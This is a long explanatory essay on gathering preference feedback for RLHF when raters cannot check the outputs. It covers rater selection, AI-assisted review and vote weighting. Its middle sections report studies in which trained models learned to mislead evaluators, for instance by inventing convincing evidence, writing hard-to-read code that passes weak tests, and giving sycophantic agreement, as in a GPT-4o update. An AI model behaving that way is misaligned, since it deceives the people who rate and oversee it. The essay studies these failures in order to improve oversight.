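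However, the formula keeps the clinician's weights. Removing inconsistency closed only 0.03 of the 0.18 gap between the average clinician and the best weighted sum, and most of the rest came from giving some scores too much or too little weight. Pooling all 29 clinicians raised consistency from 0.77 to 0.89 but improved the match with the best weights only from 0.68 to 0.72. If each clinician had misjudged the weights differently, pooling should have brought the combined weights much closer to the best ones, so many of the clinicians probably had the same misconceptions. Goldberg quotes Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser's warning that a formula built this way will copy any misconceptions the judges share.

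In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) combined 35 studies and found that formulas copying judges were generally more accurate than the judges. They found no clear evidence that this advantage depended on the field or on whether the judges were experts, so it seems fairly general.

A reward model can gain in the same way, because it gives the same text the same score every time and learns from many raters at once. If some raters miss an error because they are tired and others catch it, the reward model can learn that such errors are bad and penalise them more reliably than any one rater. It gains less if the developer has already pooled many ratings of each pair, just as copying the pooled clinicians brought no improvement. If nearly all the raters overvalue citations, the reward model will consistently overvalue them too.

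Unlike Goldberg's formulas, a reward model may also learn to rely on cues that its raters never used. The formulas could use only 11 test scores, all of which psychologists had designed to measure something relevant, whereas a reward model picks up its cues from the text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models with people on pairs of answers that differed in surface features. The models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. On average, the features had a correlation of 0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. A reward model can therefore remove some of its raters' mistakes and add others.

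### An experiment on training for approval

If raters reward answers for looking right, training could make wrong answers more convincing without making correct answers more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge outputs from before and after training.

In one task, a model based on Llama-2-7B answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which option was correct for each question. In the other task, a model based on DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

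For the questions, the researchers used two reward models. One was trained on public votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers, and the other on human judgments of this task. For programming, the researchers observed that raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

| | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
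|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, raters' approval rates rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the models were barely more accurate. With the task-specific reward, raters judged outputs less accurately than chance. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible raters. Raters also spent about as long on outputs produced after training as on those produced before.

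The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made it harder to read. Raters had to rely on their own tests instead, and some wrong programs passed all of them.

### How well does that experiment hold up?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reported serious problems with the code. During training, the program cut each passage so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model didn't see the passage at all. When the three repeated the training, their model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. A model trained this way can't learn to be right, so it can raise its reward only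 by arguing more persuasively.

They then fixed one of the three settings, the questions with the general reward. They supplied the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They didn't repeat the human ratings, so although the model improved, we can't tell whether its remaining errors were easy to spot.

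The programming result may be more reliable. The same kind of cut affected about a third of the programming problems, and a strict limit on output length could have encouraged dense code. But the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, though they didn't retrain the programming model.

In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers say that many companies truncate long inputs too. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters with no time to check a long source. The second point is partly persuasive, since a rater who can't follow a proof is rewarding an argument without being able to check it. But the trained model usually wasn't given the relevant part of the passage either, whereas a model writing a proof its rater can't follow may still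 be able to make it correct. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, where being right is often the easiest way to earn a reward.

Newer work supports parts of the mechanism but doesn't repeat the whole test. Shapira and colleagues studied *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They added a user's wrong answer to factual questions, then generated 64 replies for each one that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

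Shapira and colleagues then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more candidates made the final reply more sycophantic on prompts where agreement earned a higher reward, and more truthful on the others. As in the Bradley-Terry example, the effect of stronger optimisation depended on the sign of the reward gap. The experiment doesn't show that raters failed to notice the false statements, because some raters may prefer a supportive reply even when they know it is wrong.

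*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after preference training, more than 80% of a model's responses earned the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. Misleading language also became more common. On a test of political neutrality, for instance, vague "weasel words" increased by about 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%. People may have good reasons to like clearer or warmer writing, so higher satisfaction alone doesn't mean the evaluators became less accurate.

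In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's widely used GPT-4o made it extremely sycophantic. Lambert describes a user who told the model they felt like both a god and a prophet. It answered, "That's incredibly powerful." Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that production systems have learned to mislead people, but attribute this to feedback from users, not from paid raters. A user judging a reply about their own beliefs has a stake in the answer that a paid rater usually lacks.

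### How training moves outputs beyond what raters can check

Training can reduce the share of a model's errors that raters catch, even if raters don't prefer misleading answers. Suppose 50% of a model's answers are correct, 40% contain an error that raters can see, and 10% contain an error they can't. Raters reliably reject the visible errors but can't tell the hidden ones from correct answers. Training then removes nearly all the visible errors and leaves the ratio of correct answers to hidden errors at five to one, so most of the remaining errors are ones raters can't see.

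The last column of the table shows the case where raters slightly prefer the hidden errors and so choose the correct answer only 45% of the time. The penalty is still $\lambda$ = 0.2.

| | Before training | After, if hidden errors look as good as correct answers | After, if hidden errors look slightly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 83% | 65% |
| Visible error | 40% | almost none | almost none |
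| Hidden error | 10% | 17% | 35% |
| Share of errors that raters can see | 80% | almost none | almost none |

The model has improved in both cases, and a developer would be right to prefer it to the original. But raters who could see 80% of the original model's errors can see almost none of the new model's. The raters haven't changed, but their feedback has removed the errors they were good at finding. Their score on the original model's outputs therefore no longer measures how well they can find the errors that remain.

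This simple model leaves out some things that could help. Training against visible errors may teach habits, such as checking each step, that prevent hidden errors as well. Shapira and colleagues point out that training can only amplify answers that the original model sometimes gives. If a model almost never makes a hidden error, training has little to amplify. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's repaired experiment is also a hopeful sign, because accuracy rose a good deal even though the reward came from general human preferences.

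*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends collecting new preference data as the model's outputs change. This keeps the reward model up to date with the new outputs, but it doesn't make raters better at judging them. If raters can't distinguish the new model's correct answers from its hidden errors, another round of comparisons between them adds only guesses, or pushes the model further towards the errors if those look better.

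The programming raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment may have been in this position. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote. The raters were wrong 31.3% of the time on the original model's programs and 45.7% on the trained model's, so a developer who had checked them only on the original model's programs would have underestimated their error rate on the trained model's.

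## How should feedback on unfamiliar outputs be collected?

If raters can no longer find most of a model's errors, asking them the same question about newer outputs won't help much. A data team can look for better-matched raters, find out which outputs they are likely to misjudge, ask a different question, use a test instead of an opinion, or give raters an AI assistant. The team has to settle most of this before collection starts, because there is little time afterwards. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes a smaller contract with a data supplier that costs about $500,000 and lasts six weeks. The data arrives weekly, and the developer hopes to see the model improve by week four or five.

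### Matching raters to narrow topics

A developer can infer little from a biology degree about whether someone can judge an answer about one family of proteins. The quickest way to find out is to ask them. For their near-expert condition, Hwang and colleagues had raters sort questions into those within, near and outside their expertise. They then dropped the questions outside it and gave priority to those within it. Sorting takes little time and should keep raters from being assigned questions far outside their expertise, such as a programmer being given questions about inheritance tax.

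Sorting doesn't catch gaps that raters don't know they have. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) gave specialists almost every advantage that self-sorting can offer. They recruited PhD-level researchers in fields such as control theory and public health, and each proposed six research questions in an area where they had published as first author. AI systems wrote a report on each question, and each researcher picked the three reports they felt most confident about.

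The specialists then judged whether the scientific literature supported claims in those reports. The claims included 143 test items, and the specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. They got 60.8% of the test items right.

That figure needs careful interpretation because Huang and colleagues had inserted an error into 120 of the 143 test items, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists got 56 items wrong, and only 23 items were sound, so they must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 altered claims. They might have scored better on a batch with fewer errors. The experiment didn't test them outside their fields, where they would presumably do worse. But a published specialist who feels confident about a report can evidently still miss a lot in it.

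A short topic test gives the team some evidence of a rater's knowledge that doesn't depend on the rater's own opinion. In *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), people had to answer 7 of 10 background questions on a research paper's subject before judging videos about the paper. They also rated their own familiarity with the subject, and the average rating was 3.7 out of 5.

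A background test measures what raters know, but they also have to find mistakes. *SafeTutors* (2026), a paper on AI tutors, used a test closer to the real work. Some annotators saw five sound science questions and five flawed ones, and had to classify at least eight correctly. Others confirmed or rejected labels on ten tutoring conversations, and 24 of the 33 crowd workers who took this test passed. *Xpertbench* (2026) describes a more expensive version, in which experts take an exam in their field and then complete a trial task, which a senior colleague reviews.

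Ten items are enough to exclude most people who are guessing, but too few to measure skill precisely. The table shows how often raters would pass if each item had two possible answers.

| Rater's true accuracy on such items | Passes 8 of 10 | Passes 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5% | 1% |
| 60% | 17% | 5% |
| 80% | 68% | 63% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% |

A pass mark of 8 out of 10 excludes about a third of the raters who are right 80% of the time. If specialists are scarce, the team could retest people who score 6 or 7. It makes sense to start with sorting, which takes almost no effort, and then test people only on the topics they claim. The test items should come from the narrow topic and include polished wrong answers, because a rater who can define the terms may still accept a false step.

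Hwang and colleagues suggest that near-experts may be better than specialists for predicting what ordinary users would think of a report, because specialists can have expectations that most readers don't share.

### Finding the outputs that may defeat raters

Even a well-matched rater will get some outputs they can't judge. Before paying for ratings, the team could try to find these outputs by having several AI models rate them and checking where their ratings differ.

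Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models answer yes-or-no questions about texts from 14 political science studies, such as whether a text concerned fiscal policy. If a share $p$ of the models says yes, their disagreement is

$$G = 2p(1-p)$$

This is 0 when the models are unanimous, 0.14 when one of the 13 dissents, and 0.50 when they split seven to six.

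For two of the studies, the researchers recruited five political scientists who worked on those subjects. The specialists read the ten texts from each study on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. Pairs of specialists gave the same answer 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most and 60% of the time on those where the models agreed least. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so 60% is little better than chance.

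With only 20 texts in each group, the exact figures could easily have come out differently. The texts also came from the two extremes, so moderate model disagreement would be a weaker warning. But the same pattern held across all 14 studies when the three researchers coded 100 texts from each. The models disagreed about three times as much on texts that divided the researchers.

Vague instructions can also cause this kind of disagreement, even when the text isn't too hard for the raters. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one study, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among the three researchers rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A team should therefore read a sample of the disputed outputs before hiring specialists, since clearer instructions may settle some of the disputes for much less money.

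The models can also agree on a wrong answer. On the texts where they agreed most, they matched one another 98.6% of the time but matched the specialists only 89.5% of the time. It is unknown who was right when the models and specialists disagreed. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, likewise found that models tended to agree with each other more than people did, and they treat this as a possible sign of bias. Models trained on much the same text may share an error that can't be detected from a unanimous vote.

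A single model's confidence is another possible signal, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind and ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences. They measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of crowd workers was right 71.3% of the time. Using the crowd's verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

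In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on a wider range of problems, using GPT-5-mini and more than 420 crowd workers. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference far too small for the study to detect reliably. On three tests of spotting deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The crowd workers were also a poor backup. They were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of all items, though specialists might have done better.

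Model disagreement and low confidence help the team decide which outputs specialists should review first. The team should also send specialists a random sample of the outputs on which the models agree, because otherwise nobody will look for errors the models share.

### Asking a different question

A rater asked which of two reports is better has to combine accuracy, coverage, sources and style into one answer. Hwang and colleagues found that near-experts' overall preferences matched an AI judge's verdict on coverage in only 25% of comparisons. When the same raters scored coverage directly, they agreed with the judge in 58%. The AI judge's verdicts can't be treated as ground truth, but the raters' overall preferences were clearly a poor measure of what they thought about coverage.

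Raters needed 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports, and 90 minutes when they also scored the separate qualities. At the study's average pay of $31 an hour, this raised the cost of each set of three reports from about $25 to $47.

When feedback involves checking claims, everyone should also be given the same claims to check. Hwang and colleagues at first let the raters and the AI judge each choose which claims to check. When both checked the same ones, agreement on the two citation measures rose from 50–63% to 69% and 75%.

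If the team wants a single preference at the end, it can combine the separate answers by a fixed rule. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) gives one for answers based on legal documents. When the documents contain the answer, the rule compares two responses on whether they attempt an answer, then on faithfulness to the documents, correctness and completeness, and the first difference decides which is preferred. When the documents don't contain the answer, the rule prefers a response that declines to answer. With this rule, a fluent style can't compensate for an unsupported claim. The rule also produced many ties, and discarding them left the researchers with only 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons.

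A different format can also change which items look ambiguous. Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 graduate students judge the same 720 pairs of answers both by scoring each answer and by choosing between them. Overall agreement was similar, but only about a quarter of the items with strong disagreement in one format had it in the other. When raters disagree about a pair, the team may want to try another format before deciding that the pair is impossible to judge.

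#### Letting raters say "I cannot tell"

If a form requires a choice, raters who can't judge the outputs have to guess, and their guesses are recorded as preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends adding an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, tracking how often raters use it, and not penalising them for it. Paying raters only for completed choices would penalise them, because a rater who declined a hard comparison after 20 minutes of reading would earn nothing for that time.

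Raters should have separate options for "both bad" and "cannot judge". *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) let annotators choose A, B, "Tie", or "Both bad / cannot judge". When a rater picks the last option, the team can't tell whether the rater was sure that both answers were wrong, which is a judgment it can use, or couldn't follow either answer.

Once raters can decline, the outputs they judge are no longer a fair sample. Suppose a batch has 700 familiar comparisons, on which raters are right 85% of the time, and 300 unfamiliar ones. On 180 of these, raters know they are guessing and are right half the time. On the other 120, a misleading cue makes them feel sure, and they are right only 40% of the time. If they decline whenever they know they are guessing, the data changes as follows.

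| | Raters must choose | Raters may decline |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons kept | 1,000 | 820 |
| Unfamiliar share of those kept | 30% | 15% |
| Accuracy overall | 73% | 78% |
| Accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons | 46% | 40% |

Overall accuracy has gone up, although nobody judged anything better. The data on unfamiliar outputs has become worse, because the guesses that had been diluting the error are gone, and only the confident mistakes and some correct answers are left. If the reward model treats all the unfamiliar comparisons as one kind, the gap in favour of the worse answer grows from 0.16 to 0.41.

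When raters decline to compare unfamiliar outputs, it is better to keep those comparisons, record their topics and send them to other raters than to force the original raters to guess. If the team deletes the declined comparisons, the model gets less feedback on the outputs that raters found unfamiliar, and the remaining feedback may be misleading.

#### Confidence, reasons and time

The form should also record how sure raters are, even though confidence often falls too little on hard cases. A rating of how much better the chosen answer is gives similar information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. The "slightly better" choices were less consistent, so the researchers tested their models only on pairs that people had called "much better". That made the test more reliable but removed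 the close calls. A training set built this way would have the same kind of gap as one that left out the comparisons raters declined.

A sentence or two of reasons can reveal problems that a rating alone doesn't show. In an experiment with teaching videos reported in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), all 12 experts accepted a biology video that put DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. One wrote that they didn't have the knowledge to judge the point, but their score alone would have counted as a vote for the video. Written reasons also let a later reviewer dispute a rater's argument instead of just outvoting the rater.

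Raters of unfamiliar outputs need time and access to sources. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* warns that people in a hurry rely on superficial features. Huang and colleagues needed over 400 hours of expert work to produce 944 checked claims, an average of at least 25 minutes each, and they note that a difficult claim can take hours. Few teams could spend that long on every sentence of a long report. Huang and colleagues therefore had experts check about 40 claims per report, choosing those that were important or likely to be wrong.

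### Using an outcome instead of an opinion

For some outputs, the team can find out which answer is right without relying on a rater's impression. This is easiest for programs, where the team can prefer one that passes a good set of tests over one that fails. Lambert describes doing the same for instructions that a program can check, such as writing a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g.

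A program can check the poem's first letters, but it can't tell whether the poem is any good. Code tests can likewise miss bugs, and they don't measure whether the code is easy to read or does what the user had in mind. Wen, Zhong and colleagues' programming experiment suggests that training on weak tests is risky. The team should have someone who knows the task write or review the tests, and it should keep some tests out of training.

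Formal proofs can settle correctness much more completely. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported in November 2026 that several independent programs had accepted the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody has to rely on an expert's impression that its steps are valid. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, and judge whether a proof explains anything. Landymore reported that mathematicians were struggling to understand this one.

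Most proofs that a model writes for users are in prose, so the team would have to translate them into Lean before checking them. A formal proof shows that the theorem is true, but the translator may have repaired a false step in the original argument. The check helps raters choose between two prose proofs only if it follows each argument closely.

Research ideas take far longer to check. In Si and colleagues' study, carrying out one idea took 103 hours on average, so comparing two would take about 206. A team can test only a handful of pairs this way, and it should choose them at random. If it tests only the ideas that raters liked, it won't learn how the others would have done, just as Hogarth's personnel manager never learned how rejected candidates would have done. One experiment can also fail because of a bug or bad luck, so its result is only partial evidence about the idea.

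Sometimes the team can learn which answer was better just by waiting, for example when two answers predict next quarter's sales. By the time the result arrives, the six-week contract may be over and developers may have replaced the model. The result is then of limited use for training that model, but the team can still use it to see which raters judged well.

Searching the literature is an option between asking for an opinion and running an experiment. It works when somebody has already studied the question. Huang and colleagues point out that their AI fact-checkers can't run new experiments, so they can't settle a claim if published studies don't address it or disagree about it. Such claims are often the ones that make a research output new.

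### Giving raters an AI assistant

For the many outputs that are impractical to test, the remaining way to make raters more accurate is to give them AI help. An assistant can search for sources, criticise an answer or suggest a verdict. It may find errors the rater would miss, but the rater may also accept its mistakes.

#### Evidence or verdicts?

Jain and colleagues tested which kind of help works best. Separate groups of crowd workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Some worked without help, and others saw different parts of the AI fact-checker's output. The main results are for the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about.

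Showing raters only search results and quotations from the sources improved their accuracy when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Raters with this help were right on 79.3% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. On the sentences that the AI had misjudged, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be chance.

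When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were right on 84% to 86% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. In another version, the AI argued for both verdicts, which prevented the extra mistakes but brought no benefit.

In a later round, crowd workers from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations and search results no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were working alone. A team that adopts an AI assistant should keep a small group of raters working without it, so the team can tell when the assistant stops being useful.

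In their experiment, Xu and colleagues also found that suggestions helped mostly when they were right. They showed crowd workers the AI's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on questions where it had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's answer was correct. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. People tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

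Xu and colleagues also had the AI break questions into smaller ones for people to answer. This helped with long reading passages, where the parts could stand alone, but didn't help at all with detecting deception. For one conversation, the AI produced subquestions about gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A data team that splits a judgment into parts should check that the parts still cover what it wants to know.

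Critiques have had similar results. Jain and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment with CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find faults in code. The model did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model did alone.

#### Specialists who checked the AI's work

Most of those raters were crowd workers. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the specialists who had scored 60.8% on the test items then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of AI fact-checkers, with instructions to accept a change only if the AI had the stronger evidence. After three rounds with increasingly capable AI systems, the specialists' accuracy reached 90.9%.

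The first round shows where the improvement came from. The percentages that Huang and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of test items.

| Specialist at first | AI | Specialist afterwards | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

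The specialists accepted 32 of the AI's 40 useful corrections and resisted 19 of its 23 bad ones, which is much better than blind deference. But when the specialist and the AI were both wrong, the review fixed none of the items, so an assistant can supply knowledge a specialist lacks but doesn't protect against errors they share.

Some of the increase to 90.9% may have come from the experts looking at the same claims again, because no comparison group repeated the work without AI. The three reviews added a moderate amount of work, taking 34.5% of all the expert time, while the first, unaided round took the other 65.5%. In a simulation where the experts reviewed a random three-quarters of the disputes, accuracy still reached 89.5%. The AI added little to the total cost, at $1.16 per claim for one version of the fact-checker.

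#### How many planted errors did experts catch?

Dong and colleagues tested whether experts notice an AI assistant's mistakes. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos on ten qualities, from 1 to 5. They then saw the assistant's scores and explanations, said how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the assistant's scores to be at least two points too high or too low. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong, but didn't mention the planted errors.

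After removing doubtful cases, the researchers had 26 planted errors. The experts caught these errors 44% of the time and wrongly disagreed with 10% of the AI's sound scores. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. They also caught larger errors more often, noticing 29% of the scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

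If an assistant gives 1,000 verdicts and 100 are wrong, experts with these rates would flag 44 of the wrong verdicts and 90 of the right ones. Only about a third of the flags would mark real errors, and the experts would miss the other 56 errors. The flags are useful for choosing which verdicts to review again, but not reliable enough for correcting the assistant automatically.

These rates may be too optimistic for unfamiliar outputs. Dong and colleagues kept only planted errors that an expert could recognise from the video itself, without outside knowledge. A rater who doesn't know a field will often face errors that require outside knowledge to recognise.

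Still, experts who missed an error usually didn't adopt it. They revised 21% of their scores where the AI's score was planted, and only 17% of those revisions, about 11 of 312 ratings, moved towards the false score. One likely reason is that they had committed to a score before seeing the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which asking for an initial decision reduced overreliance on AI.

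The experts' average error on the scores that the researchers had not altered fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's comments. The reference scores came from a researcher who had read the same comments, which biases the comparison in the AI's favour. The improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against reference scores made without AI. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because no group scored the videos twice without seeing the AI's comments.

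The AI assistant caught the misplaced DNA copying that all 12 experts had accepted, which is a strong reason to use one for unfamiliar outputs. The evidence favours having raters answer first, then showing them sources and specific criticisms, and keeping their answers from before and after. The AI's overall verdict is best left out, at least where the AI is unsure. Near-experts need this precaution most, since they switched to the AI judge's answer more often than deep experts did in Hwang and colleagues' study. The assistant should also come from a different developer than the model under review, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that both make the same mistake.

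### A plan for 1,000 comparisons

This example uses a hypothetical batch of programs, mathematics, research plans and long factual reports. The numbers below are invented, but the hours use the working times from the studies where possible.

The team first picks out 250 comparisons that a program can check for correctness. It then sets aside five randomly chosen pairs of research plans for real experiments. Five AI models from different developers judge the other 745. The models disagree on 220, which go to specialists. They agree on 525, of which a random 50 also go to specialists and the other 475 go to raters who have claimed the topic and passed a test on it.

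| Route | Comparisons | Human work per comparison | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program checks correctness | 250 | 10 minutes to review the tests | 42 |
| Matched raters | 475, plus 50 in which both answers passed the program's check | Two raters, 15 minutes each | 263 |
| Specialists | 270, plus 40 that matched raters declined | One specialist, 60 minutes | 310 |
| Experiments | 5 | 206 hours | 1,030 |

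Of the 250 comparisons with a program check, 160 have one answer that passes and one that fails, so the check decides them. In 50, both answers pass, and matched raters choose the clearer one. In the other 40, both fail, so the team records them as "both wrong" and doesn't ask anyone for a preference.

The matched raters check a fixed list of claims, separately give an overall preference, and state their confidence and reasons. They can answer "both wrong" or "I cannot tell" for the same pay. In this example, they decline 40 comparisons, which then go to the specialists.

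Before the specialists start, the team reads about 20 disputed comparisons to see whether the instructions are causing the disagreement. Each specialist then gives a first answer alone, looks at sources and criticisms found by an AI assistant, and gives a final answer. Each comparison is assumed to take an hour, which is a guess based on Hwang and colleagues' raters, who took 90 minutes to read and score three reports. The specialists settle 250 of the 310 comparisons and can't judge the other 60.

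Without the experiments, the plan takes about 615 hours, or $19,000 at Hwang and colleagues' average rate. Recruitment and topic tests would add to that cost, and many specialists charge more. The five experiments would cost another $32,000, so a team with a limited budget should drop them first, or replace them with questions whose answers will become known without an experiment.

The random sample of 50 comparisons on which the models agree is worth keeping even on a small budget. If the models are wrong on 10% of these comparisons, the sample will contain about five errors, and specialists who catch half would find two or three. That is too few to estimate the error rate well, but enough to warn the team that agreement among the models isn't reliable for that kind of output.

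Suppose a batch of 1,000 pairs yields 900 preferences, 40 pairs marked "both wrong" and 60 that nobody could judge. The team shouldn't fill in those 60 with a majority vote or an AI verdict. If many of them concern the same few topics, the team knows which specialists to look for before the next delivery, and where the trained model will have had little or no useful feedback.

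## How much weight should each rating get?

When two raters choose different answers, the data team has to decide how much weight to give each choice. The best weight depends on how accurate each rater is on that kind of output, so a rater who should get the most weight on familiar outputs may deserve the least on unfamiliar ones.

### When the team knows each rater's accuracy

Suppose raters make mistakes independently, and a rater is right with probability $p$. The ideal weight for that rater's vote is

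$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The team adds up the weights behind each answer and chooses the answer with the larger total. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this rule to Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors if each answer is equally likely to be right before anyone votes. A vote from someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen answer by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and taking logarithms turns that multiplication into addition.

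Suppose rater A is right 90% of the time in a familiar field, and B and C are each right 60% of the time. A's weight is 2.20, while B and C have 0.41 each, so A outvotes the two of them combined. This is correct, because A is still right 80% of the time when B and C both disagree with A. It would take six raters like B to outvote A.

Now all three move to a new field, where A's accuracy falls to 55% and the others stay at 60%. A's weight should fall to 0.20. If the team keeps the old weights, it will follow A even when B and C both disagree, although B and C are right about 65% of the time in those cases.

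| Verdicts that are right | Familiar field | New field |
|---|---|---|
| A's old weight, so A always wins | 90% | 55% |
| Equal weights | 79% | 62% |
| Correct weights for the field | 90% | 62% |

In the new field, the old weights do worse than a simple majority vote. Even the correct weights do no better than a majority vote, because any two of the three raters can outvote the third.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

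A team rarely knows its raters' accuracy. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate it from the pattern of agreement among raters, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) traces to the problem of recovering patients' true responses from recorded answers. For comparisons with two options, a simple version works like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each comparison as a provisional answer.
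2. Count how often each rater matches the provisional answers, and treat that share as the rater's accuracy.
3. Weight the votes by those accuracies to get a probability that each answer is right.
4. Estimate the raters' accuracies again from these probabilities, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

With many comparisons from the familiar field, the first estimates for A, B and C would be 82%, 76% and 76%. They would be 78%, 70% and 70% after another round, and approach their true values of 90%, 60% and 60% over many more rounds.

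This works because accurate raters agree with other people more often than inaccurate ones do. A agrees with B on 58% of comparisons and with C on 58%, but B and C agree with each other on only 52%. Let $c$ be twice an agreement rate minus 1, which gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. If all three raters are right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent, then

$$p_A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{c_{AB}\,c_{AC}}{c_{BC}}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04}} = 0.9$$

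The three agreement rates can come from different comparisons, so a team that can afford only two raters per comparison can still use the method if it keeps changing which raters are paired.

Dawid and Skene's full model gives each rater a separate error rate for each true answer. That helps when, for instance, a rater almost never rejects a sound proof but accepts many flawed ones. Estimating the extra rates takes more data, and *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) reports that the model tends to overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns as if they were real.

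### When the majority shares an error

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes a model in which each rater behaves the same way throughout and raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Unfamiliar outputs can break both assumptions, because a rater's accuracy may drop when the topic changes and several raters may follow the same misleading cue.

Suppose raters B and C always choose the answer with more citations, which is right only 40% of the time on some new kind of output. Rater A checks the citations and is right 80% of the time. B and C always agree with each other, and A agrees with them on 44% of comparisons. Dawid and Skene's method would then estimate that B and C are right 100% of the time and A only 44%. The final verdicts would be right 40% of the time, half as often as A's. Collecting more comparisons would make the estimates more precise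 without correcting them.

Known answers can correct this. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to set the starting estimates for two AI classifiers that were labelling code comments, and assumed from the start that the classifiers were right more often than wrong. Starting estimates can still drift in later rounds, so a team worried about shared error should keep the known answers fixed throughout. In the example above, even 50 known answers would probably show that B and C did much worse than A.

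### Adding difficulty and topic

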